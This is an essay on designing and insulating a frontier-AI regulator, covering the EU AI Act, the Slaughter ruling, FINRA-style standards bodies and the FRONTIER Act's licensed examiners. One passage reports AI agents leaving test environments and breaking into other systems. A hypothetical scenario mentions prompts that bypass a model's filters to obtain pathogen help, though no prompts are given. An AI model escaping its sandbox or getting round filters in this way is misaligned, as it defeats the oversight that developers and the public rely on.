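The EU chose weaker wording for AI. Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". It also requires adequate staff and money, but it omits the word "complete" and sets no minimum term or limits on dismissal. A country could plausibly give the job to an office inside a ministry, although the Court may later interpret "independently" more strictly. The Act sets a higher standard for certain sensitive uses of AI, including in policing, border control and the courts. For these, countries must choose either a data protection authority or a body that meets equivalent conditions.

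Article 70 also doesn't cover the oversight of general-purpose models, which is the job of the European Commission and its AI Office. The EU treaties require the Commission to be completely independent of national governments. But the Commission also promotes Europe's AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States, so when its officials investigate an American developer, the Commission has industrial and trade interests in the result.

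### What US law still permits

Congress probably can't copy the European model. In Trump v. Slaughter, its June 2026 ruling on the Federal Trade Commission, the Supreme Court let presidents dismiss the heads of agencies like it at will. The Court exempted the Federal Reserve because of a long tradition of independence, and Mukunda points out that no AI agency could claim one. He concludes that a non-partisan expert agency is now "functionally impossible". This seems too strong, because dismissal is only one way to influence a regulator and Congress can still limit some of the others.

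Congress can still create a board with staggered terms, which is harder for a company to win over than a single head. A president who respected the terms could replace only a few members at a time, but one who didn't could dismiss everyone at once, or just enough members to stop the board from working. The National Labor Relations Board could not decide cases for most of 2025 because President Trump had dismissed a member and left it without a quorum. The effect on AI would depend on whether companies need a licence to release a model, which Sunstein leaves open. If they do, a board without a quorum can't approve anything, so a president who wants models released has a reason to keep it running. If the board can only intervene against dangerous models, a president can let every model through by leaving it without a quorum.

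A dedicated levy on developers would stop Congress or the White House from underfunding the regulator through the annual budget. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld a broadly similar arrangement for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its money from the Federal Reserve. But a president who controls the head of an agency can also control its spending. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, requested no money for the next quarter.

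Congress could require an agency to publish its test results by a fixed date. Under such a law, the order the administration reportedly gave in June 2026 to stop CAISSI's public reports would have been illegal, and someone with the right to sue could have challenged it. But officials could still soften a report before it appears or classify the most important findings. Sunstein himself suggests that the commission's first report might have a classified version.

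Courts can make it harder for a new agency head to undo a predecessor's work. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a car safety rule because the agency hadn't given adequate reasons. Two years later, however, the Court held that judges should normally not review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. Court review is therefore better at protecting existing rules than at making a reluctant regulator act.

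The Frontier Act, a House bill, has the same weakness. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or use after finding in writing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Frontier Act section by section* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office, provisional orders would expire after 45 days and final ones after 90, unless the Secretary renewed them. These limits would restrain a Secretary who wanted to punish a company, but wouldn't stop one from ignoring a dangerous model.

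The Government Accountability Office audits federal agencies for Congress. Congress can remove its head, who serves a 15-year term, but the president can't. The Frontier Act would require the office to report every year on whether independent verification organisations, the private examiners that the bill relies on, were still independent of the AI industry. The office can embarrass a regulator or an examiner, but it can't order a company to do anything, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws.

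A president can't dismiss a state regulator. New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI safety, creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB53 APCP analysis* (2025) describes a California bill that would require companies to report critical incidents to a state emergency office within 15 days. If federal testers kept quiet about a dangerous model, a state could still ask questions. But a state office is still under a governor, and it may lack access to classified evidence about weapons.

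The federal government can also take away a state's power to regulate AI. A Senate draft would have overridden state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. President Trump's December 2025 executive order threatened to withhold federal funds from states that regulate AI, according to a report by Maui Now, a Hawaiian news site, on a bill to block the order. The White House argues that a patchwork of state laws would hold back American innovation. That is a reasonable concern for companies that operate nationwide, but if the president controlled a single federal regulator, the country would have no other regulator to question its decisions.

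Sunstein suggests that a president could publicly promise to respect for-cause protection for the commission's members. He concedes that nobody could enforce the promise but thinks it could still be important. It would make a dismissal look like a broken promise, which might deter a president, but only one who cares about credibility with Congress or the markets. It also wouldn't bind the next president.

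Several of these devices work better together. A president could dismiss a commissioner over an unwelcome finding, but if the law had already required the commission to publish it, the dismissal would come too late to hide the finding. Congress could also ask its own auditors to look into the case, and a state could act on the published evidence. These measures would make the dismissal less useful, though they would not keep the commissioner in office. That is probably the best Congress can do while the Slaughter ruling stands.

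### Who holds the experts to account?

Supporters of an AI regulator can argue that it would be democratically accountable even if nobody could dismiss its leaders over policy. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly when Germany claimed that democracy required ministers to answer for what the authorities did. The Court said that parliament could choose the authorities' leaders, define their powers in law and require them to report on their work, while courts could review their decisions. Sunstein's commission would have to follow public procedures when it made rules and defend its penalties before a judge. Auditors could check whether it had spent its money properly and followed its own methods.

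This is a good answer to the worry that experts might be corrupt, careless or lawless. It is less convincing about choices that expertise can't settle, such as how much to delay useful medical research for a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe. Congress could address the trade-off in the commission's mandate, but the "sentence or two" on costs and benefits that Sunstein suggests would leave most of the choice to the commissioners. Judges wouldn't supervise that choice closely either. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told them to be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science, as an AI regulator often would.

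Supporters of an independent regulator can accept that its experts would make some political choices. If they didn't, a minister facing an election or a company selling a model often would, and neither would have to publish reasons that a court could examine.

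## The case for a regulator that answers to elected leaders

The opposing view is that presidents and ministers should make these political choices because voters can remove them from office. One such choice is how much of its lead over China the United States should give up to make a catastrophe less likely.

### Who should answer to voters

In 1789 James Madison told the first Congress that officials of every rank should depend on the president, and the president on the community. Chief Justice John Roberts built on this "chain of dependence" in the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). If one person is responsible for how the government enforces the law, voters know whom to blame when it goes badly, whereas the president can deny responsibility for an independent commission's decisions.

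Roberts also doubted that independent agencies escape politics. Congress still controls their budgets and questions their leaders, so an agency that is free of the president may become more obedient to Congress. In support, he quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who is now a justice and joined the dissent. An AI regulator could come under pressure from a committee chair whose state is home to a large developer, and voters in other states could do little about it.

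Public opinion has already had some effect on AI policy. In September 2026, after grassroots opposition to data centres in both parties, President Trump said technology executives had agreed to give more money to local schools or help reduce energy costs (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). But while people can see a data centre and their own electricity bill, they can't see whether officials accepted a weak safety test, and may learn of it only after an accident.

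Elections are also a crude way to control a regulator. A voter who likes a president's tax policy but not his AI policy has one vote for both, and a second-term president can't run again. He still has some reason to care what voters think about AI, because his party can lose seats over it, but voters have less control over the regulator than Madison's image of a chain suggests.

### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

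In Myers v. United States (1926), the Supreme Court upheld President Wilson's dismissal of a postmaster and held that presidents may remove executive officers at will. It made an exception in Humphrey's Executor v. United States (1935). President Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), although the law allowed this only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt, reasoning that the commission exercised no executive power because it mainly helped Congress by investigating and the courts by judging cases.

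Later rulings undermined this reasoning. In 1988 the Court acknowledged that the FTC's powers had been at least partly executive even in 1935. It refused to extend the exception in 2010 to an audit regulator whose members had two layers of protection from removal, and in 2020 to a consumer finance agency with a single protected director.

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled Humphrey's Executor.

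Roberts started from the Constitution, which gives the executive power to one president. Nobody can enforce every law alone, so the president needs subordinates, and he can't be responsible for what they do unless he can dismiss them. The first Congress accepted this in 1789, when it recognised that the president could remove the heads of departments. The FTC now enforces some 80 statutes by writing binding rules, judging cases in-house and suing companies for penalties. Roberts concluded that these are all executive powers, and that Congress couldn't give them to people the president can't dismiss. He added that under Slaughter's theory, Congress could take over the Commerce Department or the Environmental Protection Agency in the same way.

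In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, called the decision "egregiously wrong". She argued that the founders had never adopted a general rule that officials could be dismissed at will. In her reading, the debate of 1789 settled that the president had a power of removal, but not whether Congress could limit it. She also relied on 140 years of political practice, according to Paul Weiss's summary of the dissent. The majority replied that a long practice can still be unconstitutional.

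Sotomayor warned that the ruling shifts "tremendous power over broad swaths of American life" to the president. FindLaw lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies whose independence she thought the ruling threatened. The commission licenses a dangerous technology, as several proposed AI regulators would. If the president can dismiss its members over policy, he could almost certainly dismiss the members of an AI licensing board.

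### What the Court left undecided

The ruling covers the people at the top of an agency. Jones Day (2026) notes that it doesn't directly address protections for lower-ranking officers and civil servants, but gives the government an argument for removing those protections too. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and made no exception for the civil service, although other precedents still protect federal workers. Whether those lower-level protections survive may matter more for AI than the question the Court answered, since civil servants run the tests.

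Roberts also said that not every office Congress creates has executive power. He contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress to legislate. Congress could therefore try to create a protected body that examines frontier models and reports what it finds. That protection would be much harder to defend in court if the body could also fine developers or refuse them a licence. Congress may have to choose between an AI agency with protected leaders and one with power over companies, or split the work between two bodies. Splitting the work fits the democratic case fairly well, because protected examiners would supply the facts and an official under the president would decide what to do about them.

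### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, in Trump v. Cook, the Court let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, keep her job for the time being. President Trump had tried to dismiss her in August 2025 over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. By law, governors serve 14-year terms unless the president removes them "for cause". The administration argued that only the president could decide what counts as cause.

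Roberts rejected this argument, this time in a 5–4 majority with Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson and Brett Kavanaugh. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Court held that judges may review such a dismissal and that a governor must first get notice and a chance to respond, though perhaps only in writing. The cause must also be substantial, which depends partly on how serious the misconduct was and how closely it relates to the job. The Court didn't decide whether the allegations against Cook were true or sufficient. Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) notes that presidents can still dismiss governors if they establish cause more carefully.

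The Court upheld the protection itself on historical grounds. The First Congress had created a national bank whose directors answered to private shareholders, and the Second Bank of the United States had similar independence. Roberts saw the Federal Reserve as their successor and concluded that the founders had wanted to keep monetary policy free from political interference. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw a "serious tension" between this and the FTC ruling.

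An AI regulator could make a good policy argument for the same treatment, since politicians face similar temptations over AI and interest rates. But the Court relied on what the founders did, and the Congressional Research Service expects the justices to look for founding-era precedents if other agencies claim an exception.

The nearest founding-era precedent for government testing seems to be the board that checked the quality of the Mint's coins from 1792. Its members included the Chief Justice and several Cabinet secretaries. Sotomayor cited the board as an early example of partial independence. The majority answered that the president could have removed any member from the board, even the Chief Justice, though he would have kept his seat on the Court. The board therefore offers little support for an independent AI regulator.

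Congress could try to use the exception by giving the Federal Reserve oversight of AI, but this would probably fail too. The First and Second Banks influenced the money supply but did not license technologies. Jones Day notes that justices on both sides of the Cook case saw open questions about how much executive power even the Federal Reserve may exercise while its governors have protection from removal. The Fed's independence may be least secure in its supervision of private banks, which is the part of its work most like what an AI regulator would do.

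### The White House accord

President Trump's position goes further than the Court's ruling. On September 14, 2026, he wrote that the only control AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. He was objecting to new restrictions in general, not specifically to a separate regulator, but his position implies that one is unnecessary. Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026) reported in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not* that he wanted sole authority to regulate AI.

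On September 29 President Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. The companies promised to maintain internal controls, have an independent external auditor check whether they work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". He suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it, and said he would name someone to oversee it after consulting the industry.

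The accord is one page long (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises the president on AI, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text allows that it may later make sense to turn the promises into law. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already doing some of what they promised in the accord, or had promised it before.

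The accord is a poor example of democratic control. The president put his name to it, so voters know whom to blame if it fails, but it gave him no new power over the companies, which agreed to check themselves and hire their own auditors. Speaker Mike Johnson had said two weeks earlier that the companies "can self-police", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The argument for elected control is that people whom voters can remove should make the decisions, so it does not support leaving them to the companies.

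### The Senate draft

A bill that three senators negotiated in September comes closer. The three were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, also a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The bill would give developers of the most advanced models a duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and it would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge a block in federal court. Stan, relaying a Reuters report based on unnamed aides and others close to the talks, wrote that the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would hold.

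Other bills would put the work in different departments. The Frontier Act, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would give it to Commerce, a choice Trahan defended as "out in the open where the public can see it". A bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced models, and one by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let Homeland Security order a model shut down. After the Slaughter ruling, the president would ultimately control all three departments' decisions. But the choice of department still affects what voters can learn, because a security agency can classify a finding that Commerce might have had to publish.

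In *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (Kight, 2026), Thune said that a Democratic proposal to let the Commerce Department write binding AI rules might make the executive branch too powerful. The Democrats also wanted to require testing before release, which his bill left up to companies. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

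Justice Neil Gorsuch raised a similar worry in his separate opinion in Slaughter, asking whether Congress would have given independent agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would come to control them. Senators writing an AI law today know that a president could control the regulator, so those who distrust the current president or fear the next one have a reason to give it less power. Control by elected leaders may therefore produce a weaker regulator even when most senators agree that the risks are serious.

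### The EU AI Office

The European Union also put its AI regulator under political leaders, but voters have less direct control over them. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, whose members decide important cases together, including whether to fine an AI company. Voters do not elect these members directly. National leaders propose the Commission's president, whom the European Parliament then elects. Parliament must also approve the other members as a group, and it can force the whole Commission to resign.

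Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The first major test of these powers may come soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and broken into other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such testing outside the law.

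There is evidence of outside pressure on Europe's rules, mostly from the United States. In April 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose its planned code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Commission published the code that July anyway. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

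A competition case shows how such threats could affect enforcement. In September 2025 Reuters reported that the EU's trade commissioner had held up a fine against Google while the Commission waited for the United States to cut its tariffs on cars. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later, so the pressure delayed the decision but didn't prevent it. None of these episodes shows that anyone has changed a decision under the AI Act. But if the Commission dropped its investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it did so because of the research exemption or the trade relationship. Publishing its legal reasoning would help them judge.

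### What closeness to power can bring

A regulator close to an elected leader can get money and staff quickly. Britain's AI Safety Institute began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. It soon recruited researchers from leading AI companies, which few new agencies could have done. But political priorities can change. In 2025 a new government renamed the institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

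A broader drawback of this approach is that policy can change with the government. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) warns that policy may swing more between administrations now that presidents can replace agency leaders. Mehta gives an example from finance, where a council led by the Treasury Secretary tightened its rules for naming systemically important companies in 2023 and proposed to reverse part of this in 2026. Defenders of elected control can fairly reply that when policy changes after an election, voters asked for the change. This is more convincing for how much risk a country accepts than for the tests that measure it, because an election doesn't change what a model can do.

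Another argument for political control is that an insulated regulator could itself be dangerous. An agency that can shut down data centres and inspect unreleased models would have great power over the economy and a lot of information that others lack. J. Edgar Hoover's career is a warning, although he ran a police agency rather than a regulator. He led the FBI and its predecessor from 1924 until his death in 1972, and under him the bureau collected damaging information about politicians and spied on lawful political groups. President Nixon considered replacing him in 1971 but feared retaliation.

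Presidents could legally dismiss Hoover, but that power is not enough if leaders are afraid to use it. Legal protection against dismissal would have made him even harder to remove. In 1976 Congress limited FBI directors to a single ten-year term and left the president free to dismiss them earlier. An AI regulator with access to secret models would need similar limits, and someone outside it who could see what it was doing.

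### Rewards and punishments for particular companies

The main objection to the democratic case is that a leader who controls the regulator can use it to help friends and hurt opponents. In April 1971 President Nixon phoned the deputy attorney general, Richard Kleindienst, and ordered him to drop an appeal in a competition case against ITT, a conglomerate. Nixon backed down within days. That summer the Justice Department settled its cases against the company on terms that let it keep a large insurer it had bought. By then an ITT subsidiary had pledged money for the Republican convention. Nobody proved that the pledge bought the settlement, but the public learned of the president's call only through later investigations.

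The US government may already have punished an AI company. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation. The government was using its power as a customer, and customers may normally choose their suppliers. Under the Senate draft, it could also block the company's next model.

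Court review would give Anthropic some protection in that case, but it works less well when the regulator favours a company. A company that can't release its model has a strong reason to sue. A company that gets approval too easily won't complain, and the people the model may harm usually don't know enough to go to court. A regulator controlled by elected leaders and subject to court review is therefore more likely to be too lenient than too harsh, especially when the president wants American companies to move fast.

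Since 1967, Canada's finance minister has been able to overrule the governor of the central bank on monetary policy, but only through a specific written directive that the government must publish. No minister has ever used the power. Congress could try a similar rule for AI. Examiners would publish their finding on a model, and the president could overrule them but would have to publish the reasons. The final decision would stay with the president, as the Slaughter ruling probably requires, and voters would know who had made it. But the rule would do little good if examiners softened their finding to avoid a conflict with the president.

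## The case for industry-funded standards bodies and licensed private examiners

A president can dismiss a federal examiner, but not someone who works for a private testing company. Several proposals from 2026 would therefore leave much of the testing of frontier models to private bodies under government supervision. Some would create a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for the industry. Others would have the government license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private examiners that assess whether a developer manages catastrophic risk adequately.

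### What private bodies can offer

The simplest argument for industry-funded standards bodies and licensed private examiners is that they could have more money than government regulators. According to Mukunda's figures, government pay is about a tenth of what AI researchers could earn elsewhere. A developer-funded body could pay them far more and could also afford the computing power needed for large-scale testing.

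A private body could probably change its tests faster too. A federal agency normally has to propose a rule, invite comments and respond to them before the rule takes effect, a process that often lasts more than a year. By then, new models may have made the test obsolete.

The argument for distance from the White House has become stronger since the Slaughter ruling. A private body could have hired and kept two men the administration chose to run the Commerce Department's testing unit, Colin Burns and Chris Fall. The administration replaced Burns, its first choice, because he once worked for Anthropic. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Fall resigned as director in July 2026 after about three months. Fall gave no reason, but the unit had apparently lost influence in a struggle over which departments should lead on AI.

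Critics disagree about what examiners should be independent of besides developers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some outside evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism. Donors from that movement fund a lot of research on AI risk. An examiner that takes no money from developers may still depend on people with strong views about what it should find.

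### Hassabis's Frontier AI Standards Body

The best-known proposal came from Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 14, 2026), he asked the United States to set up a standards body under federal oversight. Industry would probably provide most of the body's money, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Hassabis didn't specify how many seats the companies would get or who would choose the experts.

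The body would choose benchmarks and classify any model that scored above certain thresholds as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin. Models below the thresholds, including those from most startups and universities, would be exempt. The body would test frontier models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks, biological threats and deception, working with federal agencies and the national laboratories where national security was involved. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter. At first it would consult developers when designing them, but later it should build its own tests and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

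Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Kahn describes this as at least 30 days, but Hassabis's wording sets no minimum, so a company that handed over a model two days before release could still claim to participate. Once the assessment had proved effective and robust, a frontier model would have to pass it before its developer could deploy it in the US market.

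Hassabis thinks the mandatory stage could follow quickly, but he gives no date and doesn't say who would decide when the tests were good enough. If the companies had a say, they could always find a plausible reason to delay, because the tests will never be perfect. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who is scientific director of the safety nonprofit LawZero, told Kahn's readers that he understood the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a clear road map to mandatory rules.

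If the risks became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers. This may appeal to them because companies that slowed down on the instructions of a federally supervised body would probably have a better defence against antitrust claims than companies that agreed to slow down among themselves. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action in September, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to slow down. The subscribers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of breaking antitrust law.

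### How FINRA is governed

Hassabis modeled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. Firms that trade with the public generally have to belong to it, pay its fees and follow its rules. FINRA inspects them and can fine or expel them. It is a private nonprofit, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. Its board must have more governors who represent the public than governors from the industry.

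Even with that majority, critics accuse FINRA of being too lenient. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. In the first year that FINRA had the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it applied the label to none. SLCG, a consultancy that advises on securities lawsuits, found at least 13 candidates in public records. SLCG isn't a neutral judge, and FINRA may have had information that wasn't in those records, but it is hard to believe that no firm qualified.

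FINRA is also less independent of the White House than it appears, because it is overseen by the SEC, whose commissioners the president can now almost certainly dismiss. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a brokerage until the SEC had reviewed the decision, since a private body may not use government power without government supervision. A mandatory AI standards body would face the same problem. It could reach its own verdicts if they were only advisory, but if a failed test could keep a model off the market, federal officials who answer to the president would have to be able to overrule it, so the body would become less independent of politics as it gained power.

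### The Treasury's version

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering a similar plan (reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. The SEC would oversee the new body.

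Yang, summarizing the Bloomberg story for Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, adds that both technology and finance companies would help set the standards. It was unclear which tests the body would run and what exactly the SEC would do. The plan followed complaints from developers. In June, US export controls had forced Anthropic to take its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for a time, and OpenAI had made major changes to its Sol model at the government's request. Both companies thought these measures were out of proportion to the risk.

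Developers may therefore have hoped for more predictable rules, weaker ones, or both. Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed Hassabis's idea, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. This support from the companies that the body would test suggests that none of them expected the tests to be much of a burden. It doesn't prove that the body would be weak, because a company can sincerely prefer a clear test to an unpredictable president.

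By September the plan may have moved closer to the president. The Treasury's body would report to a Treasury official, according to Gadinis (2026) in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that in late October a task force under Jay Clayton, a former SEC chairman, was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

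### Keeping the companies' money away from the standards

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, accept that a body modelled on FINRA could work. Vinh Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer and Elham Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST, so they know the two agencies that would probably have to work with it. Their article for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, warns that a public majority on the board may not be enough, because public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time, and the board's priorities then drift from the public's.

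FINRA has never had to handle results that were themselves a national security asset. With early access to every frontier developer's models, an AI standards body would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. If it became too secretive, it would turn into an arm of the intelligence agencies without their protections, but if it avoided sensitive subjects, the United States might first learn about a dangerous capability from an adversary.

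Nguyen and colleagues also doubt that allies in Europe and Asia would accept standards from an American body funded by American companies. The public might not trust the body either if it tested only for the risks that worry companies and security agencies and ignored jobs and privacy. It would also need guaranteed access to models, because developers now grant outsiders access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. Even with access, it could certify a model only as it was on the day of the test, and the model may change the next week.

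They propose separating three functions, in both structure and funding. One organisation would define what "safe" and "tested" mean and take no money from AI companies. The companies would instead pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering body that already maintains AI benchmarks. Evaluation would be the third function.

Developers could then pay for the laboratory without setting the passing threshold. This division is sensible, but the laboratory's tools also affect the results. If the shared software can't run an AI agent for longer than an hour, examiners can't test what the agent does on its second day, even if the standard requires it. Neutral funding is also hard to secure, because Congress can cut an annual grant, and foundations that care enough about AI to pay for standards usually have views on what those standards should require.

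In an article for the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, Steele (2026) draws on the history of financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory organisations should have only a narrow role, under public oversight. This fits FINRA's history better than the later stage of Hassabis's proposal, in which the standards body's own test would decide which models Americans can use.

### The Frontier Act's licensed examiners

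The *FRONTIER Act*, which reached the House in July 2026 as H.R. 9925, would create several competing examiners. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that it would build the kind of independent institutions that other high-stakes industries rely on, instead of letting AI companies evaluate themselves. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require a frontier developer to have an IVO if it had taken in more than $5 billion over the previous three years and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

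An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official without a Senate vote, and the bill sets no fixed term and no limits on dismissal.

To get a licence, an examiner would have to submit a plan covering its tests, its staff's qualifications and its procedure for telling developers what to fix. The Under Secretary would have to find that the plan was adequate and that the applicant had shown its independence from the AI industry. Letting examiners design their own tests should help them keep up with the technology. But they would also have to judge whether a model is acceptably safe, which the bill defines as having expected benefits that outweigh its catastrophic risk. That judgment depends partly on values, and the bill would leave much of it to private companies that voters cannot remove.

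The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, but no deadline for granting a licence. Developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of the first suitable licence. An Under Secretary who never licensed anyone could therefore put off the requirement forever.

An IVO would lose its licence if it lost its independence, strayed too far from its plan or used methods that technology had made obsolete. It would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer then failed to carry out. This exception may be the bill's best protection for honest examiners, because an IVO that reports problems protects its own business.

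The rules on lawsuits seem to create the opposite incentive. If a catastrophe happened, victims could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. This immunity covers losses from a catastrophic risk that comes true, but it doesn't seem to cover losses from a false alarm, so a developer that lost a month's sales because of one might still be able to sue. Unless its contract ruled out such a suit, an IVO could face more legal risk from raising the alarm than from staying silent.

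The developer would "retain" the IVO, and presumably would pay it and could end the contract, though the bill doesn't specify either point. The bill forbids developers to tie the auditor's fee to the result in a separate annual audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. It has no such rule for IVOs, though the Under Secretary could add one to the regulations on conflicts of interest.

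If an IVO determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue the emergency orders described earlier after consulting the Under Secretary, whose agreement would not be required. A developer could challenge a provisional order at a department hearing, but would have to wait for a final order before going to court, except on constitutional claims. To protect developers from improvised restrictions, the bill would bar all federal officials, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through these orders.

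The Government Accountability Office's yearly report on the independence of IVOs would also cover how many there were and whether they could meet demand. The first report would be due within a year of the law's passage, probably before any developer had to have an IVO.

### An imagined finding

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in three weeks. Its IVO discovers a series of prompts that bypasses the model's filters and elicits help, unavailable from any public source, with spreading a pathogen. Several people would then handle the finding, and independence could fail at each step.

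1. The developer has already chosen its examiner. It could have hired another licensed firm, whose biology tests would have missed the problem.
2. The examiner needs access to confirm the finding. The developer must provide it, but a refusal would cost at most $1 million a day. Three weeks of refusal would come to $21 million, which is little for a company that has spent $10 billion on AI.
3. The examiner decides how serious the finding is. The 72 hours start when it determines that the risk is imminent, not when it discovers the prompts. If it fears losing the contract, it can ask for more tests, or call the problem a weakness to be fixed and leave it for the next regular report, which may be months away.
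4. The examiner writes its report. It must send this to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer can't suppress it. But the two sides will have talked during the testing, and the examiner may have softened its conclusions by then.
5. The Commerce Secretary decides whether to act. The bill sets no deadline for answering a referral. The Secretary must notify Congress of every emergency order but not of a decision to do nothing, so a president who wants the model released can ask for exactly that.
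6. State attorneys general who have signed up to receive referrals learn of the danger. They can sue a developer that breaks the bill's rules on access or reporting, but the bill gives them no power to block a dangerous model.
7. The public gets a summary and a redacted report. The developer has 30 days to publish them, so the model may have been on sale for nine days by then.
8. The examiner faces the consequences. The developer may hire someone else next year. If the finding embarrassed the administration, the Under Secretary could decide that the examiner's methods are obsolete and withdraw its licence.

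The third and fifth points are the most worrying, because someone can stop the process at either one by not deciding. Even fairly reliable people would let some dangers through. If the choice of examiner, the access, the examiner's determination and the Secretary's decision each had an independent 90% chance of going right, the finding would lead to an order only about two times in three.

Congress could fix part of this with two small changes. The 72 hours could start when an examiner first has good reason to suspect an imminent danger. The Secretary could be given a week to accept or reject a referral in writing, with a copy to Congress. This would create a record of any rejected warning, though it would not make the Secretary independent.

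### Competing examiners, with and without licences

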